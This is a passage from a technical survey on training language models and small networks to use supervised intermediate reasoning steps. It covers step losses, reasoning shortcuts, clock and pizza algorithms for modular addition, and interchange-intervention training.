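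$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_\ell - e_\ell(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_\ell(o)\rVert^2}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the state at the end of a phrase that describes the entity without naming it. A second term keeps the states for other people close to their original values. The table shows accuracy in per cent on 1,380 two-step questions.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| New facts only | 17 | 11 |
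| Input embedding as target | 17 | 11 |
| Vocabulary readout | 22 | 20 |
| State from reading the name | 49 | 41 |
| Question names the middle entity | 67 | 66 |

The last row shows how often the model could do the second step when it didn't have to find the entity first. The new target closed most of the gap to that rate on both models.

The form of the target affected accuracy even when Shi kept the layer, loss weight and distance measure the same. The test used 213 other questions, whose first fact was an edited version of one the model knew. Across three models, accuracy was 62–71% when the target was the state from reading the name, 25–27% when it was the input embedding, and 22–23% when it was the vocabulary head's vector for the name. Training toward that last target makes the name easy to decode with the vocabulary head, but apparently doesn't help the model use it as much as the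 state from reading the name does.

Swap tests showed that the models used the state. When Shi inserted the correct entity's state into models trained by ordinary fine-tuning or several other methods, accuracy on Qwen2.5 rose from 21–28% to 54–55%. With the state of an unrelated entity or the old entity, accuracy was at most 20%. In models trained with the new target, restoring the old entity's state lowered accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%.

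This is much better evidence of use than an accuracy gain, but it doesn't isolate the step as a single value. The model's state on reading "Japan" may also contain facts about Japan, including the answer. Training included no two-step questions, so the model didn't learn a new way to use the step. It already had a circuit for looking up facts about entities, and the target put the middle entity in a form this circuit could read.

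### Conditions that seem to favour reuse

Supervision is more likely to lead to reuse when the task is hard to solve without the supervised step. In Balesni and colleagues' training data, each middle person appeared in only one two-step question, so a model could memorise 450 answers without combining any facts. Multiplication has far too many possible questions to memorise. But how hard it is to bypass the step also depends on the model and the format. Bai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% on multiplication. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to writing the digits in a single row. When the products of the digits were arranged in a two-dimensional grid, a model with 321 parameters was enough for the task.

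The best layer for a step loss can differ from the best layer for a swap. In one of Shi's tests on the smaller Qwen3-4B, inserting the middle entity at layers 8–16 raised accuracy on the second step from 10% to 80%. Inserting it at layer 24 or later gave at most 17%, because the later layers could make too little use of it. In training on Qwen2.5, however, a target at layer 24 of 28 gave 71% accuracy on the 213 questions about edited facts, against at most 59% for a target at layer 10. Training to match a late state also changes the layers below it, so the entity was available earlier as well. With the target at layer 10, the state drifted away from the entity again before later layers had finished using it.

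A state can also become readable before later steps can rely on it. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer that runs the same two layers repeatedly. The model uses a table of rules to update a state after each input in a list. The state after input $k$ first becomes readable at position $k$ after $k$ loops through these layers.

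Zhou and colleagues replaced the hidden vector at position 8 after eight loops with the vector from another list. All 24 later steps followed the replacement exactly in all 237 usable pairs and each of ten models. This is very strong evidence that later steps use the vector, though it doesn't show that they use only the part the readout depends on.

Zhou and colleagues also tested models trained to keep their answers readable for longer. Freezing each position as soon as its answer became readable cut accuracy from 100% to 4–6%, but freezing it four loops later did not lower accuracy. Later steps therefore needed a later version of the state than the first readable one, so a step loss based only on readability could target the wrong loop.

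A model trained from scratch doesn't inherit circuits that bypass the step, but it has to learn both to produce the step and to use it. Fine-tuning can draw on circuits that already use the step, as it did with Shi's target, or it can damage them. Shi retrained Qwen2.5 on facts it already knew. On two-step questions for which the model knew both facts, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 75% to 57%, while adding the new target raised it to 89%. The advantage of fine-tuning therefore depends on whether the supervised state matches what the existing circuits read.

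The timing of supervision may determine which route the model learns first. Zhou and colleagues trained their swapped models with a loss only at the last position of each list. But they began with lists of one input and gradually extended them to 32, so every intermediate state was also the final answer to a shorter problem. The model had to get each state right before training moved on to problems that required further steps.

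Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, also trained the steps first. He looped the middle 12 layers of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained it to follow rules such as "Ben passes to Max. Max passes to Eve." After each loop, the vocabulary head had to give the next name. For the last 1,000 updates he scored only final answers, but 625 of 640 intermediate states on new problems were still correct afterwards. When the model ran for longer than a problem required, it gave the next name in the chain in 357 of 384 cases and repeated the answer in only one.

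The extra names suggest that each loop uses the step by applying the rule to the current name. The fact that the correct states persist is weaker evidence, because once the answers are right, the answer loss provides little gradient to change the steps, so they might survive for a while even if nothing used them. Shapiro also used a looped design, in which the same weights can perform successive steps without a second copy of the function, so the result may not carry over to ordinary transformers.

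Steps that come early in training can still lose their influence, as when Coconut became less responsive after latents replaced the written steps. The labels also need to differ from step to step. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes a small experiment in which every loop of a looped model had to predict the same next token. The average cosine similarity between the first and last loops' states rose from 0.47 to 0.82, and accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell. A loss applied to the final answer at every step favours computing that answer as early as possible, which leaves less for later steps to do.

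## Tasks with several valid sequences of steps

A *decomposition* is a way of breaking a task into intermediate steps that lead to the right answer. Many tasks have more than one, so a model can follow a valid decomposition without using any of the steps its trainer labelled.

### Two ways to count the pens

In the pens question, a model that adds first gets 27 from 3 × 9, while one that counts by colour gets it from 12 + 15. The two agree on every question of this kind, because for $n$ boxes with $r$ red and $b$ blue pens each,

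$$n(r+b) = nr + nb$$

If both models do their arithmetic correctly, we can't tell them apart by their answers to any set of test questions, even if we edit the original question. For example, both models answer 30 if each box has 5 red pens instead of 4.

An intervention can distinguish them because it produces a combination of values that no question would produce. The table shows each model's answer after a change to the question or to one internal value.

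| Change | Adds first | Counts by colour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 red pens in the question | 30 | 30 |
| Internal 9 becomes 10 | 30 | 27 |
| Internal 12 becomes 13 | 27 | 28 |

The same number can also appear in both decompositions. With 3 red and 6 blue pens in each of three boxes, 9 is both the number of pens per box and the total number of red pens, so reading a 9 from the model doesn't show which solution it uses. Changing that 9 to 10 reveals the solution, because the answer becomes 30 if the model first adds the pens in one box and 28 if it first totals each colour.

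An intervention on one question shows only what the model did on that question. If three boxes each hold 98 red pens and 2 blue ones, a model might add first because 3 × 100 is easy, but it might total each colour separately when each box holds 20 red pens and 7 blue ones. A researcher would have to intervene on many questions to find out how often the model uses each method.

### Forward and backward search

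Graph problems such as those in ProsQA can also be solved in several ways. In the example about Tom, who is either a lempus or a scrompus, a forward search starts at Tom and reaches terpus, then brimpus, then lempus. A backward search starts at lempus and reaches brimpus, then terpus, then Tom. A label of "terpus" for the first designated state therefore fits only the forward search.

A model can answer without finding the path. Exactly one of the two options is reachable from Tom, so the model could search backward from scrompus, fail to reach Tom, and choose lempus by elimination.

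Researchers can again distinguish these solutions with an intervention. Suppose the question also contains a chain from rempus to scrompus, and a researcher changes "terpus" to "rempus" in the first designated state. A model that searches forward from that state now outputs scrompus, while one that searches backward and writes "terpus" only for the readout still outputs lempus.

Two models can also take the same steps but choose them by different rules. PrOntoQA is a dataset of true-or-false questions about invented categories, such as whether Max is wooden. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, point out that a simple rule solves the whole dataset: start at Max and keep moving to the category that leads to the most other categories. In one question, Max is both a vumpus and a lorpus. Vumpuses belong to two other categories and lorpuses to one,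 so the rule gives vumpus, which is correct.

This rule finds the whole path without searching. A step loss can't distinguish the rule from a real search, because the labels give the value of each step but not the reason for choosing it. Adding a few irrelevant statements about lorpuses to the question might distinguish them, since the additions should make the rule fail but not a search.

### Counting the alternatives for XOR

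In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) count the alternatives in a related setting. They study neuro-symbolic predictors, in which a neural network turns an input into concepts and a fixed rule computes the answer from them. Training usually scores only the answer, so the network can learn concepts that give the right answers but have the wrong meanings. They call this a reasoning shortcut.

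Let $g$ be the true concepts, $\beta(g)$ the answer that the rule gives for them, and $\alpha$ a map from the true concepts to those the network outputs. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of maps that the network could learn, the number that give the right answer on every input in the data is

$$N = \sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\big[\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.

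XOR gives a small example. It takes two bits and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the network applies the same map to both bits. There are only four maps from one bit to one bit:

| Map applied to both bits | Answer for 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Always correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the bit alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Flip the bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Always output 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
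| Always output 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

So $N = 2$. A network that flips both bits still gets every answer right, even though it gets every concept wrong. More data can't correct this, because the table already covers every possible input.

The number of working maps grows quickly if the network can process all the bits together. For two bits, it can send each of the four inputs to either of the two pairs with the same XOR, which gives $2^4 = 16$ working maps. For three bits, where the answer is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, there are $4^8 = 65{,}536$. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of predictor on all eight three-bit inputs, and collected 30 runs of each that fitted the answers almost perfectly. All of these runs learned a shortcut, but none did when the researchers made the network process each bit separately. This restriction helps a lot with three bits because, if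 all three share one map, flipping all of them reverses the answer.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces these shortcuts to symmetries, which are changes to the concepts that leave every constraint satisfied. Flipping both bits is a symmetry of XOR. In the paper's example, a network must match four outputs to four digits using only facts about their sums, and it can swap two of the digits without violating those facts.

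Training on a second task can help distinguish between solutions that fit the first task equally well. When Marconato and colleagues trained predictors on the sums of a few pairs of handwritten digits, the predictors scored 0 out of 100 on identifying the individual digits. Training on both sums and products raised the score to at least 98. Similarly, a trainer could add the question "How many pens are in one box?" The model would have to compute the 9 to answer it, but would not have to use the 9 when computing the total.

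### Correct labels that the model ignores

Labelling the bits removes the ambiguity about what they mean. Marconato and colleagues prove that if every concept has a label on every possible input, the only map that fits is the one that leaves the concepts unchanged. This is enough for their predictors because the rule takes only the concepts as input.

A language model's later layers can use the input as well as the designated states, so labels on those states don't fully determine how the model computes its answer. Suppose the later layers compute a one-bit answer $f(g, c)$, where $g$ is the pair of bits in the question and $c$ is the pair written in the designated states. There are 16 combinations of $g$ and $c$. If the labels and answers are all correct in training, they fix $f$ only for the four combinations in which $c = g$. The output for the other 12 can be anything, so $2^{12} = 4{,}096$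 different functions fit the training data.

One of these functions computes XOR from the written bits alone, and another computes it from the question alone. The 12 combinations that training does not constrain never occur when the model runs normally, but an intervention can create them. If the question contains 01 and a researcher changes the written bits to 11, the first function gives 0 and the second gives 1.

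### Clocks and pizzas

Networks trained on the same data learn different algorithms in practice. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two main algorithms found in small transformers trained to add modulo 59. Modular addition wraps around like a clock, on which 10 o'clock plus 3 hours is 1 o'clock. Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers around a circle.

The clock algorithm adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum, 390°, is the same direction as 30°, where 1 is. To add the angles, the network has to multiply coordinates of the two points, as in the identity $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$. Attention makes this multiplication possible.

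The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 10 and 3 is at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. The midpoint between 12 and 1 is also at 15°, but almost at the rim, and the midpoint between 6 and 7 is directly opposite, at 195°. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on this line through the centre, so the network can determine the answer from which line the midpoint is on. This requires only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute easily.

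For one circle, with $w$ the angle between consecutive numbers, the scores for a candidate answer $c$ are

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Both scores are highest when $c$ is the correct sum. The extra factor in the pizza score shrinks towards zero when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle. Their midpoint is then close to the centre, so its direction is hard to determine. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. One pizza network got 100% of sums right, but only 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues restricted it to a single circle.

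The networks gave identical answers, but small changes to the numbers' vectors distinguished them. In the pizza algorithm only the sum of the two vectors matters, so a small change to either one has the same effect on the scores. These effects were 99% similar in a pizza network and 33% similar in a clock network.

The algorithm a network learned depended on its architecture. Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the attention was replaced with a fixed, equal weighting of the inputs. Networks with mostly normal attention learned the clock algorithm, and those with mostly fixed attention learned the pizza algorithm. Wider networks needed a higher proportion of normal attention to learn the clock algorithm.

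Many networks probably did something else. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles. Some of the others used lines or three-dimensional curves. The paper leaves these arrangements for future work.

A step loss on the sum would not distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm. Both produce a vector that points towards the sum's place on the circle, and the vectors differ only in length. A linear readout with one row for each place on the circle would therefore make the same top prediction for both.

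It is also debatable whether these are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that they are two versions of one more abstract method. Both kinds of network contain groups of neurons that respond to numbers at roughly regular intervals, such as every fourth number. One group narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and several groups with different spacings together identify the answer. The paper compares this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after several divisions. So a trainer who wants a network to use particular steps also has to decide how much detail to specify.

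### Valid steps outside the labelled solution

A step loss on one solution does not remove every trace of other valid solutions. Fan and colleagues tested this with LOTUS, which trains blocks of latent positions to spell out the labelled steps. They sampled other correct solutions to GSM8K training questions from a larger Llama model and kept only those absent from the training data. Across 341 questions, they compared three sets of numbers: those only in the labelled solution, those only in an unseen valid solution, and random numbers from other questions. They excluded every number that appeared in the question or the answer.

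Each number was scored by the highest probability the vocabulary head gave it at any latent position. This was typically about 93% for numbers from the labelled solution, 1.4% for numbers from the unseen solution and 0.03% for random numbers. Of the unseen valid numbers, 64% were among the top five predictions at some position, and 15% were the top prediction.

In one question that closely resembles the pens problem, a bus driver works 2 hours a day, driving at 12 kilometres per hour for three days and at 9 for two days. The labelled solution calculates the hours at each speed first: 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 12 = 72, then 2 × 2 = 4 and 4 × 9 = 36, for a total of 108 kilometres. Another solution starts with the distance per day at each speed, 2 × 12 = 24 and 2 × 9 = 18. At one latent position, 24 had a probability of 77%, and at another, 18 had a probability of 14%.

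The 24 appeared at position 142 of 150, in the sixth block. The labelled solution has only five steps, so in this example, at least, the alternative step appeared where the step loss had no target.

The labelled positions can also show a valid solution that differs from the reference. In a test question, James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week. The reference solution counts the sprints first (3 × 3 = 9, 9 × 60 = 540), but the first two blocks decode to 3 × 60 = 180 and 180 × 3 = 540. The model answered correctly, but a comparison with the reference would mark its first step as wrong. Some of the 29% of step tokens counted as errors in LOTUS's readout may therefore belong to valid solutions.

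The random numbers are a weak control because they came from other questions and often couldn't easily be calculated from the question at hand. A model that multiplied numbers from the question almost indiscriminately would also give 24 a higher probability than a random number. A better test would compare valid steps with plausible but useless calculations from the same question. Fan and colleagues only read the latents, so their results also don't show whether the 24 affected the answer.

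### Searching for steps in Coconut and CODI

Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for complete solutions in the latents of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained with Coconut or CODI. They limited the search to GSM8K because the models could nearly always give the same answers to ProsQA and PrOntoQA without latents.

Their first method searches for known solutions. It takes the ten tokens that the vocabulary head scores highest at each latent and works backward from the final answer, checking that the numbers used in each step appear earlier than its result. For Coconut on GPT-2, it found the reference solution in 54% of the problems the model answered correctly. Including other known solutions, with a median of five per problem, raised this to 65%. Allowing steps to take numbers directly from the question raised it to 93%.

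The other three models rarely had the question's numbers in their latents. The method found a known solution in 65% to 71% of their correct answers when it could take numbers from the question, and in 8% to 17% when it could not. As a control, it looked for five random solutions from other problems, and found at least one in 2% to 8% of cases. So the method didn't find known solutions just because the latents contained enough numbers to fit any solution.

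Even a long list of solutions can leave out the one a model uses. In one problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The reference solution adds Monic's 36 and Bo's 40 to get 76, then adds Rani's 46. Coconut's latents contained 36 and 46 but not 76, which suggests the model added all three numbers at once. The list didn't include that solution because every alternative on it had the same number of steps as the reference. Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that listing every valid solution is impractical and often impossible.

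Their second method works without a known solution. It assumes that the highest-scoring whole number at each latent is the result of a step, and looks for calculations that could have produced it. It then changes a number in the question and checks whether the result changes as the calculation predicts.

For example, in one problem, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. One latent contained 17, which could be 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. When the researchers changed the 5 to a 6, the first calculation would give 16 and the second 18, and the latent changed to 16. In all, the first calculation matched the latent in three out of three such tests, and the second in only one.

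The researchers ran this method on 460 problems and counted a solution as verified if every step in it passed. Among the problems that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, they verified a solution for 93% if each step had to pass one of three tests, 84% if it had to pass two, and 67% if it had to pass all three. The rates were much lower when the model answered incorrectly (by up to 62 percentage points) and for Coconut on Llama (by up to 49 points).

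Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that these models often follow the expected solution. Their verification is good evidence that a latent contains the result of a particular calculation, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on that result. Because they test this by editing the question, a model that counts pens by colour could pass if its latents also contain an unused 9. Changing 4 red pens to 5 would turn the 9 into a 10 and the answer into 30, as would happen if the model used the verified solution.

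Some interventions do provide evidence that models use intermediate results. Earlier work that Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite found that CODI stores the two intermediate results of three-step problems in its third and fifth latents, and replacing hidden states confirmed that it needs them. Liang and Pan also replaced CODI's hidden states on their two-operation chains of modular arithmetic, using states from a question with a different intermediate value but the same last input. This changed the answer mainly at the marker before the latents and at the first two latents. The value was still readable in the later latents, but replacing it there had almost no effect.

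A valid solution can also skip early steps. In Liang and Pan's chains, multiplying by 25 and adding 1, modulo 50, gives 1 if the previous value is even and 26 if it is odd, so nothing else about that value matters. Multiplying by 0 and adding 1 gives 1 whatever came before. A model can therefore often get the right answer from the end of the chain, which may be why CODI kept only the last one or two intermediate values in longer chains. With a prime modulus, multiplying by anything except 0 preserves all the information about earlier values. Accuracy fell with prime moduli, and the intermediate values became harder to read or disappeared.

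### Which decomposition to supervise

A trainer can respond to this variety by imposing one decomposition, accepting any valid one, or finding out which one the model uses.

Imposing one decomposition makes the model much easier to inspect, because people know where each value should be and what it means, and can compare the same step across questions. The intended meanings matter most when other tasks will reuse the steps, since other meanings can give the same answers in training but fail in a new task. Marconato and colleagues describe a self-driving car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. A model that classifies pedestrians as red lights makes every stopping decision correctly. But if engineers reuse its concepts in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive at pedestrians.

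The step loss also penalises correct reasoning that uses different steps. If a model already counts pens by colour, it may lower the loss most easily by computing a separate 9 for the readout. Its architecture or earlier training may also favour a solution other than the supervised one, as fixed attention favoured the pizza algorithm over the clock algorithm.

Accepting any valid decomposition avoids this penalty. If $V$ is the set of valid sequences and $p_k(s_k)$ is the probability that the readout of the $k$-th designated state gives to step $s_k$, the loss could be

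$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{any}} = -\log \sum_{s \in V} \prod_k p_k(s_k)$$

Suppose two designated states may hold either (9, 27) or (12, 15), and the model gives these sequences probabilities of 1% and 98%. A loss equal to the negative log of their total probability is about 0.01, whereas a step loss that accepts only (9, 27) would be about 4.6. With the first loss, about 99% of the gradient would reinforce (12, 15), so training would mostly preserve the model's existing solution.

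Mixing both kinds of label in the training data would not have the same effect. If each appears half the time and nothing in the question predicts which, the ordinary step loss is lowest when the first state gives 9 and 12 equal probability and the second does the same for 27 and 15. A quarter of the combined probability then goes to (9, 15), which belongs to neither solution. The answer loss may not prevent this, because it doesn't depend on the readouts.

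To accept any valid solution, the trainer has to list them all, and the crab problem shows how easy it is to miss one. A permissive list may also include useless solutions, such as writing 27 in every state. People who read the states have to work out which solution the model wrote for each question. The model can also write 12 and 15 in its states while computing its answer from a 9.

The remaining option is to train the model first and study its decomposition afterwards. This avoids pushing the model towards an unnatural solution, and it is the only one of the three options that starts from evidence about what the model computes. A researcher could use Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method to propose steps, then change each step's value inside the model and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

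It is also the most laborious option, and it may fail. Zhong and colleagues could not explain many of their networks, even though each network only added two numbers. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of an algorithm in parallel, and modest changes to the architecture produced a different algorithm, so researchers might have to start again for each new model. A decomposition found this way may also be of little use to people, since knowing which line a midpoint lies on does little to help someone check a sum.

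For a pretrained model, it probably makes sense to study how the model decomposes the task first and then supervise those steps, provided people can understand them. If interventions show that a model counts pens by colour, the trainer can label the 12 and the 15 instead of the 9. The model is then less likely to compute a separate value for the readout, and Shi's results suggest that supervision works better when it matches what existing circuits can use. But training could still change which solution the model uses, so the trainer would have to repeat the interventions afterwards.

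## Training on interventions instead of readouts

Researchers can also train a model on the swaps they use to test a finished one. A trainer replaces the 9 in the designated state with a 10 from another question, and penalises the model unless its answer changes to 30. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2021) introduced this method as interchange intervention training.

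### The swap loss

The trainer first writes the intended steps as a small program. For $n$ boxes with $r$ red and $b$ blue pens each, the program is

$$s = r + b, \qquad y = n\,s$$

The trainer then assigns the variable $s$ to part of a hidden state, for example the readout subspace of the designated state. Call this part $z$. For an original question $x$ and a donor question $x'$, the trainer makes the same swap in the program $C$ and the network $N$, and compares the results:

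$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}} = \sum_{x,\,x'} \mathrm{CE}\Big(N_{z \leftarrow z(x')}(x),\; C_{s \leftarrow s(x')}(x)\Big)$$

The subscripts mean that $z$ and $s$ take their values from the donor question, while everything else comes from the original. The ordinary answer loss stays in the objective.

Suppose the original question has three boxes with 4 red and 5 blue pens each, and the donor has two boxes with 4 red and 6 blue. One training swap then goes as follows:

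1. The program takes $s = 10$ from the donor and $n = 3$ from the original, so its answer is 30.
2. The network runs on the donor question, and the trainer stores $z$.
3. The network runs on the original question with the stored $z$ in place of its own.
4. The loss is $-\log p(30)$.

As in the earlier tests, a model that copies its total from an unread direction still answers 27, and a leaky model answers 20, so both have a high loss.

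The gradient passes through the original run and, through the swapped part, into the donor run, so one update can change both how the early layers write the 10 and how the later layers use it. But this loss doesn't require the 10 to be linearly readable. The network may encode it in any form its later layers can use, so a trainer who also wants to read the state still needs a step loss.

### The cost of ignoring a step

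Suppose the answer does not depend on $z$ at all. The network then gives the same probabilities $q$ to the original question whichever donor the trainer picks. Without a swap the target is 27, and with the swap above it is 30, so the two losses add up to

$$-\log q(27) - \log q(30) \;\geq\; 2\log 2 \approx 1.39$$

The loss is lowest when each answer has a probability of one half. If the donors lead to $K$ different answers equally often, the average loss is at least $\log K$, which is about 2.3 for ten answers. Extra width or depth can't lower this limit. The network constructed earlier, which writes the step into spare coordinates and never uses it, has a step loss near zero but can't have a low swap loss.

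At the other extreme, Geiger and colleagues prove that if the swap loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the program correctly predicts the result of every such swap. None of the terms in the loss can be negative, so if they add up to zero, each of them is zero.

A small example in the same paper shows how a network can answer perfectly and still fail swaps. The network decides whether two inputs are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

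$$h_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1, which happens only for the input (1, 1). When $h_1$ comes from (1, 0) and $h_2$ from (0, 1), the program combines two true values and gives "true", but the network's sum is 0.95, so it answers "false". Of the 32 possible swaps, 6 fail, for an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%.

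One training update on a failed swap raised swap accuracy to 100%, mainly by increasing the two larger weights. But perfect accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. The weights of 0.05 did not change, so each unit still contains a trace of the other input that is now too small to alter any answer.

### A comparison with linear readouts

Geiger and colleagues also compared swaps with a linear step loss on the same network. Each input was a square of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. They assigned each digit's value to the matching quarter of an early layer. In one version, they trained the network together with four linear readouts that predicted the digits from these quarters. They left certain digits out of each corner during training, then tested how well the network handled them.

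| Training | Test answers correct (%) | Swap accuracy, training images (%) | Swap accuracy, test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.0 | 88.8 | 20.6 |
| With linear readouts | 0.0 | 89.4 | 20.5 |
| With swaps | 93.9 | 99.0 | 94.9 |
| With swaps and readouts | 96.0 | 99.1 | 96.6 |
| With swaps between matching corners only | 0.1 | 99.5 | 16.9 |
| With recombined images | 90.9 | 98.9 | 92.0 |

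The test results overstate the advantage of interventions. The main version of swap training could move a digit's value from one corner to another, which trained the later layers on the missing combinations. Swaps between matching corners did not provide this training, and the network failed the test. Cutting up and recombining the images worked nearly as well as the main version, without changing the hidden states.

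Swap accuracy on the training images is a fairer comparison. Training on linear readouts raised it by about half a point, compared with more than ten points for training on swaps between matching corners. This is good evidence that a step loss can succeed while doing almost nothing to make a network use the supervised values. Room for improvement was limited, though, because the network's early layers already kept the four corners largely separate.

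Training on readouts had a larger effect in a second task, where a recurrent network had to follow written commands in a grid. On unfamiliar combinations of colour and shape, swap accuracy was 44% with training on answers only, 68% with linear readouts and 71% with swaps. On unfamiliar combinations of size and shape, it was 36%, 46% and 65%. Using both the readout and swap losses gave 71% for colour and shape and 75% for size and shape. A step loss can therefore increase the network's use of supervised values, but the increase varies a lot between tasks.

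In the third experiment, BERT had to decide whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, and the program had one intermediate variable, the relation between the sentences' verb phrases. When Geiger and colleagues assigned this variable to layer 6 or later, swap training raised accuracy on both answers and swaps to nearly 100%. Training on recombined sentences also produced perfect answers, but swap accuracy was very low. So swap training can make a pretrained model use a specified step.

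### What the swap loss leaves open

The guarantee requires zero loss on every pair, but trainers can only sample pairs. *PLOT* (2026) notes that high swap accuracy is evidence for a program on the pairs researchers evaluated, but doesn't establish that the model matches the program exactly.

Parts of the network that the trainer has not assigned to any variable can also affect the output. Suppose two unassigned parts, $u$ and $v$, both hold the total counted by colour, and the network computes

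$$\text{answer} = 3s + u - v$$

The totals cancel, so the network answers 27 normally and 30 after the swap. Every swap of $s$ succeeds. But changing $u$ alone, for instance to the donor's total of 20, changes the answer to 27 + 20 − 27 = 20.

A network could also handle swaps with a separate circuit that is active only when the designated state conflicts with the question. Grant and colleagues describe a loss that might make this less likely. It pulls the swapped state towards the average of natural states with the same values. In the pens example, those natural states would come from questions about three boxes of 10. They used the loss to search for the right subspace in a trained network, not to train the network.

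### Strict training and InterpBench

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, extended the method to the unassigned parts. Their strict version picks an unassigned part $u$, replaces it with its value from a donor, and requires the answer to stay the same:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{x,\,x'} \mathrm{CE}\Big(N_{u \leftarrow u(x')}(x),\; y(x)\Big)$$

In the example above, the network would have to output 27 even after $u$ changes to 20. This strict loss works only if the trainer has assigned a place to everything the program needs. If the trainer had not assigned a place to the number of boxes, the loss would penalise the network for using that number.

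InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers whose intended computation is known, so people can use them to check interpretability methods. For 85 of them, Gupta and colleagues started from short programs, such as one that reverses a sequence, and used a compiler called Tracr to turn each program into transformer weights. Compiled weights are mostly zero, unlike those of an ordinary model, so they trained a new transformer to match each compiled one under swaps, with attention heads and blocks of neurons as the parts.

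Training of the 16 main models continued until both kinds of swap gave the right answer every time on validation data. In the models added later, the swaps gave the right answer about 99.6% to 100% of the time. Swapping any single unassigned part changed at most 1% of answers in 14 of the 16 main models, and up to 9% in the other two. Without the strict loss, unassigned parts often had large effects.

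Other interventions gave mixed results. Replacing one unassigned part with its average had almost no effect, but replacing one with zeros could change every answer in one model, though zeros are an unreliable test, as discussed earlier. More seriously, Gupta and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when they replaced all the unassigned parts with their averages at once. Accuracy then ranged from 63% to 100% among the 14 models that choose between categories, with a median of about 90%. It fell to 53% and 0% in the two models that output numbers.

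The 0% is partly due to a strict threshold, which counted an answer as wrong if it was off by 0.05. But the threshold doesn't explain all of the damage, because this model outputs a fraction between 0 and 1, and only 29% of its answers were within 0.1 of the right one.

Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing so many parts at once can put a network into an unnatural state. Training may also have left backups in the network, because it swapped only one unassigned part at a time and another could compensate. To discourage this in the later models, they included each unassigned part in the swap with probability one half.

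Even strict training specifies only what each assigned part contributes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) used strict training to build transformers with two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048 that all implement the same program. In InterpBench, the assigned parts are whole attention heads and blocks of neurons, so the training does not determine which directions inside them hold a value.

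### Interventions in language models

The closest test of this idea in recent language models is *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to report one of their own internal values, such as the activation of a particular neuron. The "program" here is as simple as possible, because the report should equal the value.

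A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained only on correct reports gave reports that correlated strongly with a neuron's natural activation. When the researchers replaced the activation with a different value, reports on neurons in late layers were usually unrelated to the new value, except near the end of the text. The model must have been inferring the natural activation from other information. Reports on some neurons in early layers did follow the new value, with correlations of up to 0.86.

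Tang and colleagues then trained on both natural and randomly replaced values:

$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{natural}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replaced}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

The last term keeps the model's ordinary predictions close to the original ones. For neurons, the replacements worked best when drawn from a range ten times as wide as the natural one. This removed most of the bypass, especially in the middle layers, and made reports on unfamiliar kinds of text more accurate. The same pattern held for attention weights and for features extracted from hidden states, and across eight models.

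These results suggest that interventions can correct a bypass that ordinary supervision leaves in place. But the model only had to report the value, not use it as a step in solving a problem. The training also did not generalize to neurons or layers left out of it, so each supervised location would probably need its own swaps.

Tang and colleagues also found that the model used overlapping but different sets of attention heads to report natural and replaced values. Some heads attended to the relevant token mainly when it held a large replacement value. This gives some empirical support to the worry that models use separate circuits for swapped states.

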